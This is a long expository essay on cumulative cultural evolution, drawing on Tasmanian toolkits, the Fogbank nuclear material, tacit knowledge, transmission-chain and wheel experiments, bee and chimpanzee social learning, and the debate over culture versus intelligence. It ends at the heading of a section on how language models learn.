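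Comparisons across many societies give mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex toolkits. Henrich cites a ranking of the food-getting tools of 23 foraging peoples, in which the Tasmanians tied for last with the Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia who had little contact with the mainland. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd counted the kinds of tool that people on ten Pacific islands or island groups used to get food from the sea. Larger populations tended to have more kinds. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71, but the Trobriand Islands had fewer than Santa Cruz despite having about twice the population. Mark Collard, one of Vaesen's co-authors, had found with other colleagues that the risk of running short of food predicted hunter-gatherers' toolkits better than population did. Among small-scale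 farmers and herders, though, Collard's team found that larger populations had more complex toolkits.

Henrich and colleagues replied, also in *PNAS*, that Vaesen's team had ignored findings linking population size to innovation rates and to the complexity of languages. Supporters of the model also cite laboratory tests in which larger groups did better. For both sides, a census may not measure N, the number of people who learn from one another. A village of 200 that trades with its neighbours may have a larger pool of learners than an isolated island of 2,000. The formula also predicts a weak relationship. Multiplying the number of learners by ten raises the highest α/β that a society can sustain by only 2.3, so differences in climate could easily hide the effect in a sample of 20 societies.

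Small, isolated populations probably lose hard skills more easily, but nobody has shown that this explains the losses in Tasmania. The Inughuit case fits a simpler explanation, that the people who could teach a skill died. Qitdlarssuaq's small group hardly changed the population size, but it included people who knew how to build a kayak.

### Fogbank

Large industrial countries can also lose techniques, because only a few people may know a particular technique. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. A plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s, and the government shut down and dismantled most of the production facilities in the 1990s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, started a programme to refurbish one type and needed more Fogbank. It had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff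 who understood production had retired or left, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's auditors. NNSA considered an easier substitute but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again.

In March 2007 NNSA found problems with the final batches from a new plant. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The extra cost was $69 million: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready during the delay.

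Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, later published an explanation: the old process had left an impurity in Fogbank that a later step depended on. Nobody had recorded or tested this. Modern purification removed more of the impurity, and the product got worse. Complete records of what the original workers knew would not have solved the problem, because the workers did not know that the impurity mattered. Similarly, the Amazonian cooks who make manioc safe do not know what each step is for. Microsoft (2016) uses Fogbank to warn programmers that documentation misses things even after a large investment in it.

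NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it called the trouble normal for any new production line but admitted that retirements had complicated the work. The Center blamed bad management and saw no proof that expertise was missing. The auditors' timeline partly supports the Center's view. The new plant opened about a year late, which halved the time for relearning the process, and the first refurbished warhead was also about a year late. But NNSA had planned to spend two years relearning the process, which it probably would not have done if it had a complete recipe.

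### What written records leave out

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi had argued more generally in 1995, based partly on interviews with weapons designers, that much of the knowledge needed to design nuclear weapons is tacit. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* explains that they contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and so pass on in documents or computer files. If designers stopped work and trained no successors, MacKenzie and Spinardi thought, the world could in a sense "uninvent" nuclear weapons.

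Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence is that physicists expected the first bomb to be easy to design. They write in an article for The Independent that Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Later programmes also took years, even when they had inside information. Soviet spies obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but Soviet scientists did not test their copy until August 1949. That delay is an imperfect measure of tacit knowledge, because the Soviets also had to find uranium and build reactors.

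"Uninvent" is probably too strong. NNSA was making usable Fogbank again by spring 2008, about a year after the bad batches, and several countries have built nuclear weapons without the original designers. People who lose tacit knowledge have to rediscover some of it, which takes time and money but is usually possible if they can run tests. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, makes the more modest claim that the erosion of tacit knowledge is one of several things that would make disarmament harder to reverse. Weapons laboratories try to prevent that erosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes an effort that includes new ways of teaching weapons staff as well as preserving records.

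A language model is in a similar position to a new team with only the files. It receives mostly explicit knowledge, and only what people have published or otherwise made available. It can read every paper on a process and still lack what nobody wrote down, such as how a good batch looks or which shortcuts fail. More documents of the same kind would not fill this gap. No document could have explained the Fogbank impurity before engineers discovered what it did by making the material and testing it. A language model would need access to similar tests, or to people who had done them.

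Software avoids one cause of loss in Henrich's model. An exact copy of a trained language model has an α of zero, so the information in it does not fade for lack of learners. However, a new model trained on an old one's output can lose information.

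## What do transmission-chain experiments show?

Psychologists can build small populations in a laboratory and change one thing at a time, which they can't do with a historical case like Tasmania. In a transmission chain, they compare early participants with late ones. They can vary how many earlier participants a learner sees, and whether the learner gets a finished object, a live demonstration or a written explanation.

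### The design and its controls

Caldwell and Millen (2008), in *Experimental models for testing hypotheses about cumulative cultural evolution*, asked people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Stirling, either to fold a paper aeroplane that would fly as far as possible or to build the tallest tower they could from spaghetti and modelling clay. They worked in groups of four, with members joining and leaving one at a time, so newcomers could watch people who had started earlier. Later participants made planes that flew further and towers that were taller. *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution* points out that everyone had the same amount of time, so the later participants had no more practice than the first.

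The designs also show evidence of copying. Mesoudi and Thornton note that planes and towers came to resemble others in the same chain more than those in different chains. Separate chains also became more alike over time, probably because some designs work better and several groups found them.

Rising scores are weaker evidence than they look, though. Suppose ten people each roll a die once, and each passes on the highest number so far. On average that number climbs from 3.5 after the first roll to about 5.8 after the tenth, although nobody has learned anything. The best roll would be just as high on average if the ten people had rolled separately. Researchers therefore need to compare the end of a chain with the best result from the same number of people working alone. They also need a comparison with one person who gets the whole chain's time, because someone with ten turns may do as well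 as ten people with one turn each.

These controls can change the conclusion. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* found that people who made baskets alone also improved their designs over several attempts, so improvement over attempts doesn't require a chain. Reindl and Tennie found no ratchet effect in chains of children building towers. The solitary control also has a weakness, since a person who builds dozens of spaghetti towers may become too bored to try anything new.

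Groups do sometimes outperform individuals. Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, used a computer game in which players combined simple resources, such as stones, into compound tools, such as axes. Each new tool could become an ingredient in the next. Groups made tools more complex than any isolated player made in the same time. The players' own reasoning also contributed a good deal to the innovations. Groups did best when they were large and only partly connected, probably because subgroups with little contact pursue different ideas for longer and so have more to combine when they exchange them.

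### Group size and the choice of teacher

Henrich's population model predicts that a larger pool of learners will keep harder skills. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in 2013 with groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 people whose membership did not change. In a computer game, players could make a simple arrowhead or a more complicated fishing net. Larger groups forgot less of what the researchers had shown them at the start, improved their designs more often, and were more likely to keep both skills.

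In 2014, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in chains of ten generations. Each learner saw the work of either one person or five people from the previous generation. Chains with five teachers became steadily better at a task in an image-editing program, while chains with one didn't improve at all. A second experiment, more like the Tasmanian case, started with people trained to tie complicated knots and measured how fast the skill disappeared. Both kinds of chain lost skill, but the chains with a single teacher lost it faster. By the last generation of each experiment, everyone who had learned from five teachers was better than everyone who had learned from one.

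However, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, found the opposite with paper aeroplanes. The smaller populations improved most, and the study concluded that larger populations may help only under particular conditions. One plausible condition is that the skill is hard to learn. Most people can already fold a paper plane, so they lose little by having few teachers, and a learner with limited time may be worse off with many designs to look through. But someone who misses a step in a single demonstration of a complicated knot has nowhere else to find it. The experiments therefore support Henrich's idea for hard skills better than they support a general rule that more people means more progress.

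Even a large population needs a way to find its best ideas. For *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues recruited 3,450 people online and arranged them in 20 populations of 12 generations each. According to a description of the task reproduced in Bownds (2022), participants saw six images with a hidden order and compared them two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. Participants earned more for sorting all six with fewer comparisons.

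Comparing every pair of six images takes 15 comparisons. No method can guarantee the correct order with fewer than 10, because six images have 720 possible orders and nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512. Clever methods can use fewer than 15, and participants rediscovered several sorting algorithms known to computer scientists. The best ones were rare and hard to pass on. They survived when learners could choose whom to learn from. Without that choice, they often died out, and populations settled on worse methods that were easier to learn.

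Letting learners choose whom to copy can keep a complicated method from dying out. Suppose, for illustration, that a learner has a 50% chance of picking up such a method from someone who uses it. If learners are assigned teachers at random, each user has one pupil on average and so passes the method on to an average of 0.5 people. A method with a single user will probably vanish within a generation or two. If that user is the best performer and five learners choose to copy them, an average of 2.5 will learn the method. Under random teaching, a simpler method that learners pick up 95% of the time lasts far longer, even if it is worse. Thompson's populations suggest that Henrich's assumption that learners copy the best performer matters a good deal.

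### A wheel that improved while understanding did not

People can copy the best performer without knowing why the method works. Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Mesoudi tested how far people can get by copying this way in an experiment in Lille, France, published in 2019. They built a wheel with four spokes and a weight on each spoke that could slide to any of 12 positions. The wheel rolled about a metre down a sloping track, and participants had five attempts to make it roll faster, with 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements to choose from.

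The wheel's speed depends on its moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass. A wheel with its weights near the hub has a low moment of inertia, so it takes less effort to spin. Placing the top and right-hand weights further out gives the wheel a better start, because its centre of mass is off to one side and falls as the wheel begins to turn. But this also raises the moment of inertia, so the best wheel is a compromise. The researchers chose this task partly because students tend to have poor intuitions about rolling wheels.

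The experiment had 14 chains of five participants each. Everyone after the first participant saw the last two arrangements that the previous person had tried, with their speeds. Participants' pay depended partly on how well the next person did, so they had a reason to leave something useful. After their five attempts, participants took a test of understanding in which they saw ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

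The average speed of the wheel on a participant's last attempt rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. In those four steps, the chains closed roughly 70% of the gap between the first generation's average and the maximum of about 154. Participants' understanding, measured by how well they predicted which wheel would win, did not improve. The average score was 4.60 out of ten in the first generation and 4.47 in the fifth.

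In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a short written theory, which began "The wheel covers the distance faster when…". This made little difference to the wheel's speed, perhaps because most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, six got one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass, 15 got one about inertia alone, 17 got one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 got one that helped with neither.

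The incomplete theories narrowed people's search. Participants who inherited a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They scored better than people without a theory on the questions about inertia, and worse on the questions about centre of mass. Participants who inherited a theory about centre of mass showed the reverse pattern. With only two properties, the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. In a problem with many more properties, such as designing a bow, the loss from a half-right explanation could exceed the gain.

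Participants seem to have had useful intuitions that the test of predictions did not capture well. They did not move the weights at random, and their wheels tended to have a centre of mass in the middle or towards the upper right, where a sensible person would look for a faster start. The result therefore doesn't show that people improve technology without thinking. The flat trend in test scores is also fairly uncertain, because the margin of error allowed for a gain of up to a quarter of a point per generation, or one point out of ten over the whole chain. No participant had 25 attempts alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chain of five does better than one persistent person.

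### The case for technical reasoning

François Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud, psychologists in Lyon, had been arguing that research on cumulative culture concentrated on social skills such as imitation and teaching and neglected people's ability to reason about physical objects. They call this ability technical reasoning, and the title of their paper *The elephant in the room* refers to it. The Lille result seemed to count against their argument. According to *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, their team's account of what followed, they then noticed a problem with the test.

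For each pair of wheels, participants in Lille could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and "no difference" was always wrong. People who expect the right answers to be spread evenly over the three options will choose it about a third of the time and lose about three points in ten. The average score of about 4.5 was higher than the 3.3 expected from guessing among three options, but lower than the 5 expected from tossing a coin between the two wheels. This flaw would have affected every generation, so it can't by itself turn a rising trend into a flat one, but it could make a modest rise harder to see.

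Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel with a steel axle instead of a wooden one and wrote longer tests without the "no difference" option. They also tested people who had never used the wheel. This time, both understanding and speed increased along the chains.

The Lyon result shows that understanding can grow as a design improves, but it doesn't show which causes which. People who inherit fast wheels may learn from them why some wheels are fast, in which case the improvement would be partly causing the understanding. The Lille experiment let people pass on their theories, to test whether understanding improves the design. This didn't make the wheels faster, but most of the theories were poor, so we don't know whether good ones would have helped.

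In a third version of the experiment, from Gothenburg, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues tested 90 people in 18 chains (*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, 2024). One group of chains followed the Lille rules, with written theories. In the second group, participants had to explain their reasoning aloud, and in the third they passed on their two best wheels instead of their last two. Neither change made much difference, and wheel speed rose in all three groups, as it had in Lille and Lyon.

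The Gothenburg team measured understanding in two ways and got different results. Participants' scores on the test with pairs of wheels were unrelated to the speed of their own wheels. The quality of their written theories, which the researchers graded from 0 to 4, rose with wheel speed and over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed, because participants practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them. That criticism is fair, but everyone after the first participant had read the previous person's theory. Someone could repeat a good sentence without understanding it much better, so the rising theory scores may partly reflect copying.

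Brain imaging also suggests that reasoning plays a role. *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others* reports that brain areas associated with technical reasoning are active when people watch others make tools or teach toolmaking. People may therefore reason about what they copy as they copy it, which would make the contrast between copying and reasoning too sharp. All three wheel experiments found that a design can improve quickly among people who explain it poorly. They don't show that it would have improved as fast among people with no idea how it worked.

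Homing pigeons give a cleaner example of improvement without insight. An earlier experiment released pairs of pigeons from an unfamiliar place and gradually replaced experienced birds with naive ones. These pairs found more efficient routes home faster than fixed pairs or single birds did. *Cognitive simplicity drives collective route improvements in homing pigeons* simulated seven ways the birds might have done this. The simplest, in which the two birds average their routes, fitted the data best. If one bird's habitual route bends 200 metres east of a straight line and the other's bends 100 metres west, flying halfway between them leaves an error of only 50 metres. Each newcomer brings a new error to average. Neither bird has to recognise the better route or know why it is better. But averaging can only bring the birds closer to a straight line, which a single bird could in principle have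 found.

### Skills that no bee or chimpanzee invented alone

The pigeons therefore fail the strictest test of cumulative culture, and other animals are hard to test against it. *Experimental assessment of capacities for cumulative culture* (Caldwell, Atkinson and colleagues, 2019) found few experiments on other species, partly because simulating generations takes many subjects. Two studies published in March 2024 used a shorter procedure. They checked that animals could not solve a problem alone, trained a few to solve it, and then watched whether others learned.

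Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, built a box with sugar solution under a lid. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then a red tab to turn the lid. Pushing the blue tab brought no reward, which makes that step hard to discover by trial and error. Bees in three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and none opened one. Many bumblebees forage for only about a week, so this was more time than most would have had in their lives. The researchers could not train a bee to push the blue tab until they put a temporary reward under it.

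They then paired trained bees with 15 naive ones, and five of the 15 learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for the first step. All five were among the ten bees whose demonstrator squeezed past both tabs in one movement. None of the other five, whose demonstrator made two separate pushes, succeeded. This could be luck, since all the successes would fall in the larger group about one time in twelve even if the technique made no difference. But an effect of technique would make sense, because the squeeze brings the useless-looking first step closer to the reward. The observers often followed right behind the demonstrator, so they may have learned by making the same movements, without understanding what the blue tab was for.

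In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) gave a kind of vending machine to each of two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get a few peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open against a spring, put in the ball and let the drawer slide back. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, though each group once broke the lid off and took the peanuts. The machines stayed for another eight months with less supervision, and no ball was found inside.

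The researchers then trained one female in each group, and over the next two months 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned the skill. All 14 had seen others succeed at least nine times. Chimpanzees that had seen more successes were quicker to start handling the machine and to solve it. But one female, Renate, saw the skill performed 406 times and never performed it herself.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees may have learned which objects mattered and where to use them, then worked out the actions themselves. That would fit the view that apes mostly reinvent behaviours within a "zone of latent solutions". The study also had no third group that kept trying without a trained model, and thieves stole most of the video from the first phase. Still, 11 months of failure followed by 14 successes is hard to explain without some social learning.

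These studies weaken the claim that only humans can learn from others what they could not invent themselves. They show less about where inventions come from, because humans designed the puzzle and supplied its solution in both. The bees and chimpanzees learned the solution, but none improved it and passed on the better version, which cumulative culture also requires.

### What the laboratory leaves out

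Human experiments have roughly the opposite problem. Participants make improvements and pass them on, but the tasks are usually easy enough for one person. Helena Miton and Mathieu Charbonneau made this criticism in a 2018 review, arguing that chains may show only that people learn faster with others, not that they can produce something no individual could. They also objected to scoring everything on a single scale, such as height or speed, because real traditions branch out and acquire new purposes. Participants asked to build a tall spaghetti tower, for example, can't decide to build a bridge instead.

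The wheel has the same limitation. In all three versions, the chains came close to the maximum speed by the fourth generation and then had almost nothing left to discover. Real technologies have no known maximum, and an improvement in one often makes another possible. Derex and Boyd's game of stones and axes is closer to real technology because players could use what they made as parts for other things, but its designers still decided in advance which combinations would work.

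The sessions are also short. A participant in Lille spent about 20 minutes on the experiment, so a chain of five generations took less than two hours of work. Participants in Gothenburg moved the weights with sliders on a screen while an experimenter adjusted the real wheel, and some were surprised to notice a real wheel in front of them. We can't learn much from this setup about skills that depend on touch and long practice.

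Participants also bring a lifetime of culture. They can read, they have used wheels since childhood, and many have studied physics. One theory in Gothenburg referred to the wheel gaining "momentum", a concept that took physicists centuries to develop. A first-generation participant therefore starts with a large inheritance that the experiment counts as zero. Transmission chains made of language models have a more extreme version of this problem.

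All this makes it risky to use the results to estimate how much of historical progress came from inheritance and how much from individual discovery. If the Lille researchers had given each participant 500 attempts instead of five, the first person in most chains would probably have come close to the best wheel, leaving little for later generations to add. With one attempt each, most of the improvement would have had to come from the wheels that people inherited. The apparent contribution of transmission depends heavily on how many attempts each person gets, which the researchers choose.

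The experiments are more useful for showing how transmission and individual search affect each other. Thompson's populations needed a few people to discover good algorithms and many others to choose those people as teachers. In Lille, half-right theories steered people away from wheels they might otherwise have tried. Inherited knowledge can preserve discoveries that most people would never make, but it can also discourage people from searching further.

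## Did culture or individual intelligence make humans powerful?

By about 5,000 years ago, people lived in almost every land habitat outside Antarctica, from rainforest to the Arctic coast. No other land vertebrate has spread so widely. Humans did this mostly with new tools and knowledge, and genetic adaptation to local conditions played a fairly small part. Researchers disagree about why our species could do this and other apes could not. Some credit our ability to learn from one another, some credit our ability to reason about causes, and others think the human brain simply handles much more information.

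### Copying and reasoning

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich argue in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Besides the stranded explorers, their main example is the equipment of the Central Inuit. Their winter footwear had five layers. Sewing waterproof seams required a bone needle that made a hole narrower than the thread. The Inuit had no springy wood for long bows, so they made short ones from driftwood, horn and antler. They lashed a web of sinew to the back of each bow, where the material stretches most and is most likely to break.

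In *The Cognitive Niche*, Pinker (2010) puts more weight on reasoning, building on an idea of John Tooby and Irven DeVore. Plants and animals evolve defences against being eaten, such as poison, armour and speed, and other species normally need many generations to evolve a way round them. People can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within a lifetime, much faster than those plants and animals can evolve a response. Cooperation and language add to the advantage, because people can share or trade knowledge, such as how to fish, and still keep it, unlike a fish they give away.

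Pinker illustrates this with the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. They recognise an occupied burrow by the insects around it, smoke out the animal and seal the other exits. On one hunt, the men had dug several holes without success. One of them tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to see how far the knot had reached, and they dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this reasoning and improvised the rest. The vine trick looks improvised, but the man may have learned it from an older hunter.

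The two accounts differ more sharply over what copying contributes. On Pinker's account, it mainly saves people the effort of repeating a discovery. Boyd and colleagues reply that this saving alone would not make a population any better at adapting. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 units and working it out takes effort worth 3, which leaves 7. Copiers skip that effort, so copying spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other copiers, more of what they learn is out of date. Copying stops spreading when copiers have the right method only 70% of the time, because they then average 7, the same as people who work it out themselves. The population is then no better off than when nobody copied.

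Copying therefore has to improve what people know, and Boyd and colleagues suggest three ways it can. People can work out the easy things for themselves and copy the hard ones. They can start from a design that earlier generations have improved. They can also copy the most successful people and combine what they learn from each. Someone who copied the shape of one good bow and the sinew lashing of another might make a better bow than either without inventing anything.

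The modern kayak keel, developed in West Greenland, came from a mix of copying, accident and reasoning. In 1824 a hunter called Jens Reimer wanted to fire a gun from a kayak, which veered off course whenever the paddler stopped to aim. He tried trailing a line behind it, then fixed a half-submerged plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder. Neither worked well. Younger hunters copied the rudder, made it badly, and hid it below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden rudder happened to keep the kayak steady, and over the next 50 years people refined it into the modern keel. Boyd and colleagues use the story to show how copying and accident produce good designs. Reimer's reasoning also contributed, since he had identified the problem and knew roughly what sort of device might solve it.

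Pinker's account implies that someone understands why a technique works and passes that understanding on, whereas the cultural account implies that people often use good techniques without understanding them. In Fiji, pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid certain fish that can carry dangerous toxins. They all observe the same taboos but give quite different reasons for them. Like the Amazonian cooks who make manioc safe, they follow a useful practice without knowing why it works. Such cases are weak evidence about how practices improve, and the wheel experiments have not settled how much understanding helps people improve them.

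### Toddlers, apes and memory

If humans were simply more intelligent in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of mental task. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this prediction on 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The tests took five hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps*. They included physical tasks about space, quantities, and cause and effect, as well as social tasks such as learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else was attending to or trying to do.

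| Average share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Social learning only | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children did no better than the chimpanzees on physical tasks but got about twice as many social tasks right. Social learning, one of three groups of social tasks, accounts for about two-thirds of their lead. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special social skills, which appear early and let children learn what their group knows. In their view, later advantages in other areas come largely from what children learn with those skills.

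The experiment cannot confirm that last step. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems, but they have had years of teaching and their brains have matured. A test at one age cannot separate these two causes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* says the result suggests that children's physical skills are still equivalent to those of our last common ancestor with chimpanzees, about six million years ago. At most, that holds for two-year-olds. Humans also ran the tests, so the apes, unlike the children, had to learn from and communicate with another species.

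Cantlon and Piantadosi, in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), have a different explanation for why toddlers and chimpanzees can perform alike. They think the main human advantage is the amount of information the mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. On their account, apes can do roughly what children can until about the age of three, when children's growing capacity lets them understand more complex rules. A small increase in capacity can make a large difference. For example, a learner who can hold four items in mind can see that AB repeats in ABAB, while one who can hold only three sees just ABA and can't find the pattern. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four things in mind.

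Some of the best evidence for this account comes from tasks that are neither social nor practical. One is learning to pick the odd object out of three, where a special instinct for language or tools would not obviously help. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees took 2,208. Children aged three to five took about 203, and six-year-olds took 96.

Greater capacity could also explain the gap in social learning. Learning by watching is demanding because the learner cannot control the pace. In a study of puzzle boxes, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned from others how to complete one or two stages, but only children learned the three-stage solution. The apes that Herrmann's team tested may therefore have had trouble following and remembering what they saw, rather than lacking a special social skill.

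Culture affects these measurements too. Three-year-olds already know many words, and Cantlon and Piantadosi report that chimpanzees trained with symbols for "same" and "different" became better at comparing relations. Some of the children's advantage in the odd-one-out task may come from having learned such words. Capacity is also hard to measure on its own because it varies with the task. After a year of practice, chimpanzees could remember the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people could. Unless researchers can measure capacity separately, saying that humans have more of it may only mean that they do better on most tests.

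### How culture could pay for larger brains

A large brain needs a lot of energy and makes birth more dangerous, so it has to bring some benefit. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) proposes that the benefit is storing knowledge, and that this can start a feedback loop. Larger brains hold more knowledge, which helps individuals survive and lets their group grow. The young in a larger, more knowledgeable group have more to learn from others, so natural selection favours better social learners. These learners can acquire enough knowledge to make an even larger brain worthwhile.

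In the team's simulation, an individual with brain size b and no knowledge has a b²/10,000 chance of dying before reproducing. That is 1% for a brain of size 10, 25% for size 50 and 100% for size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, but brain size limits how much an individual can know.

Individuals can learn alone or from others. Learning alone gives them, on average, a fraction ζ (zeta) of what their brain could hold. Copying gives them a fraction τ (tau) of what their teacher knows. Copying is therefore better on average when

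τ × teacher's knowledge > ζ × learner's brain size.

For example, a learner with a brain of size 10, ζ = 0.5 and τ = 0.9 acquires an average of 5 units of knowledge by learning alone. Copying a parent who has 5 gives only 4.5, so the learner would do better alone, but copying an unusually knowledgeable adult who has 8 gives 7.2. As in Henrich's model, a few pupils outdo their teachers and the next generation can copy them, so knowledge can rise until it reaches the limit set by brain size, at which point a larger brain becomes an advantage.

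The simulations started with 50 groups of ten individuals who all learned alone, and ran for 200,000 generations. In most runs, the population still relied mainly on individual learning at the end. Cumulative culture appeared only under a narrow range of conditions. Copying had to be very accurate, and individuals had to be good enough at learning alone to produce something worth copying. The young also needed to learn from adults other than their parents and to recognise which ones knew most. Cumulative culture was also more likely if a little knowledge made a big difference to survival and if reproduction was spread fairly evenly. When the most knowledgeable individuals had nearly all the offspring, brains grew quickly at first, but the population lost the variation it needed to develop social learning and was more likely to die out.

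The model matches some of the data on living primates. Among simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with about 0.48 to 0.61 in real primates. The match is poorer for the correlation between brain size and the length of the juvenile period. It was 0.17 in the model and 0.61 in primates, although the model and the primate data measure that period differently. Muthukrishna and colleagues also fixed the accuracy of copying in each run, so the model does not explain how our ancestors became so good at copying.

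Another model, in *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, also suggests that culture needs capable individuals. Social learning became established only when individuals had an intermediate amount of capacity, because those with too little did nothing worth copying and those with a lot had no need to copy. Some individual intelligence probably had to come first, even if culture caused much of the later growth.

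### Cumulative or open-ended?

These accounts mostly assume that cumulative culture is what sets humans apart. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman challenged this in a 2024 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Leafcutter ants, for example, also pass on something other than their own genes, and changes in it build up. A queen carries some of her colony's fungus when she leaves to found a new colony. Ants have done this for millions of years, and the fungus they farm is now genetically different from its wild relatives. Morgan and Feldman think human culture is unusual because it is open-ended, with no obvious limit to the kinds of thing it can include. They suggest that animals may find it hard to imagine long sequences of actions with smaller goals along the way, and that this limits what their cultures can become.

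Whether the ants are a counterexample depends on the definition. They are not one under Mesoudi and Thornton's conditions, because no ant learns a better way to farm from another. *The transition from animal to human culture* takes the more usual view that animal traditions generally do not improve or become more complex. But it also describes human culture as open-ended, so the disagreement is mostly about whether animal culture accumulates in a limited way or not at all.

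Morgan and Feldman's proposal gives individual minds a larger role again. Most animal tool use involves one object acting on another, according to Cantlon and Piantadosi, and animals rarely use one tool to make a second. A person who can plan several steps ahead can make a needle to sew boots for hunting on the ice. Copying the boots accurately would not by itself lead anyone to think of the needle. However, open-endedness is hard to test, because an animal tradition that seems to have stopped developing may be changing too slowly for anyone to notice.

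### Which predictions would separate the accounts?

The two sides agree more than the names of their theories suggest. Pinker accepts that people inherit much of their know-how. Boyd and Richerson again argue in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* that many people of fairly modest intelligence, improving things over generations, outdo any single genius. Cantlon and Piantadosi think an increasingly demanding culture may be one reason capacity grew. If minds and culture each drove the evolution of the other, neither alone explains the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

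Culture more plausibly explains the changes within human history. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* analysed sequences of signs made by some of the first hunter-gatherers in central Europe. These sequences could carry roughly as much information as the earliest proto-cuneiform, the forerunner of Mesopotamian writing, which appeared some 35,000 years later. The comparison does not show that the two systems recorded the same kinds of thing. But if people could already use such a system, a lack of intelligence is a poor explanation for why writing took so long to appear.

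Testing the same children every year could help separate the capacity account from the cultural one. If capacity matters most, children should pull ahead of apes on physical and social tasks at about the same time, as their memory improves. The ages at which this happens should be similar across societies. If culture matters most, children should pull ahead in social learning first, and the timing of other advances should depend on what adults teach them. Researchers would need to include unfamiliar tasks that no society teaches.

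Researchers could test the cultural account against Pinker's by following a real craft as it changes and asking the people who improve it why their changes work. Pinker's account predicts that most improvements come from people who can give roughly the right reason, while the cultural account predicts many more cases like the kayak keel, where people copy something imperfectly and keep the altered version because it works.

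Pinker also proposed a genetic test. If reasoning, language and cooperation each evolved because they were useful, many genes that particularly affect one of them should show signs of natural selection. One of his examples was FOXP2, a gene whose mutations impair speech and grammar. A larger 2018 study by Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues found no evidence of recent selection on FOXP2 in humans, which weakens that example but does not refute the general prediction. Cantlon and Piantadosi would instead expect the important genetic changes to increase the number of neurons across much of the brain. Either finding would be compatible with the cultural account, because Boyd and colleagues also expect culture to have favoured larger brains and some specialised abilities. Genetic evidence might show which abilities evolved, but it would not show whether those abilities were useful because people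 solved more problems themselves or because they learned more from others.

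## What does AI learn from human examples, and what from its own trials?

Developers train language models in stages. They choose what goes into each stage and can leave one out to see what changes, which helps them estimate how much a model learns from human examples and how much from practice. But human knowledge enters at every stage, including the one in which the model learns from its own attempts.

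### What people supply at each stage

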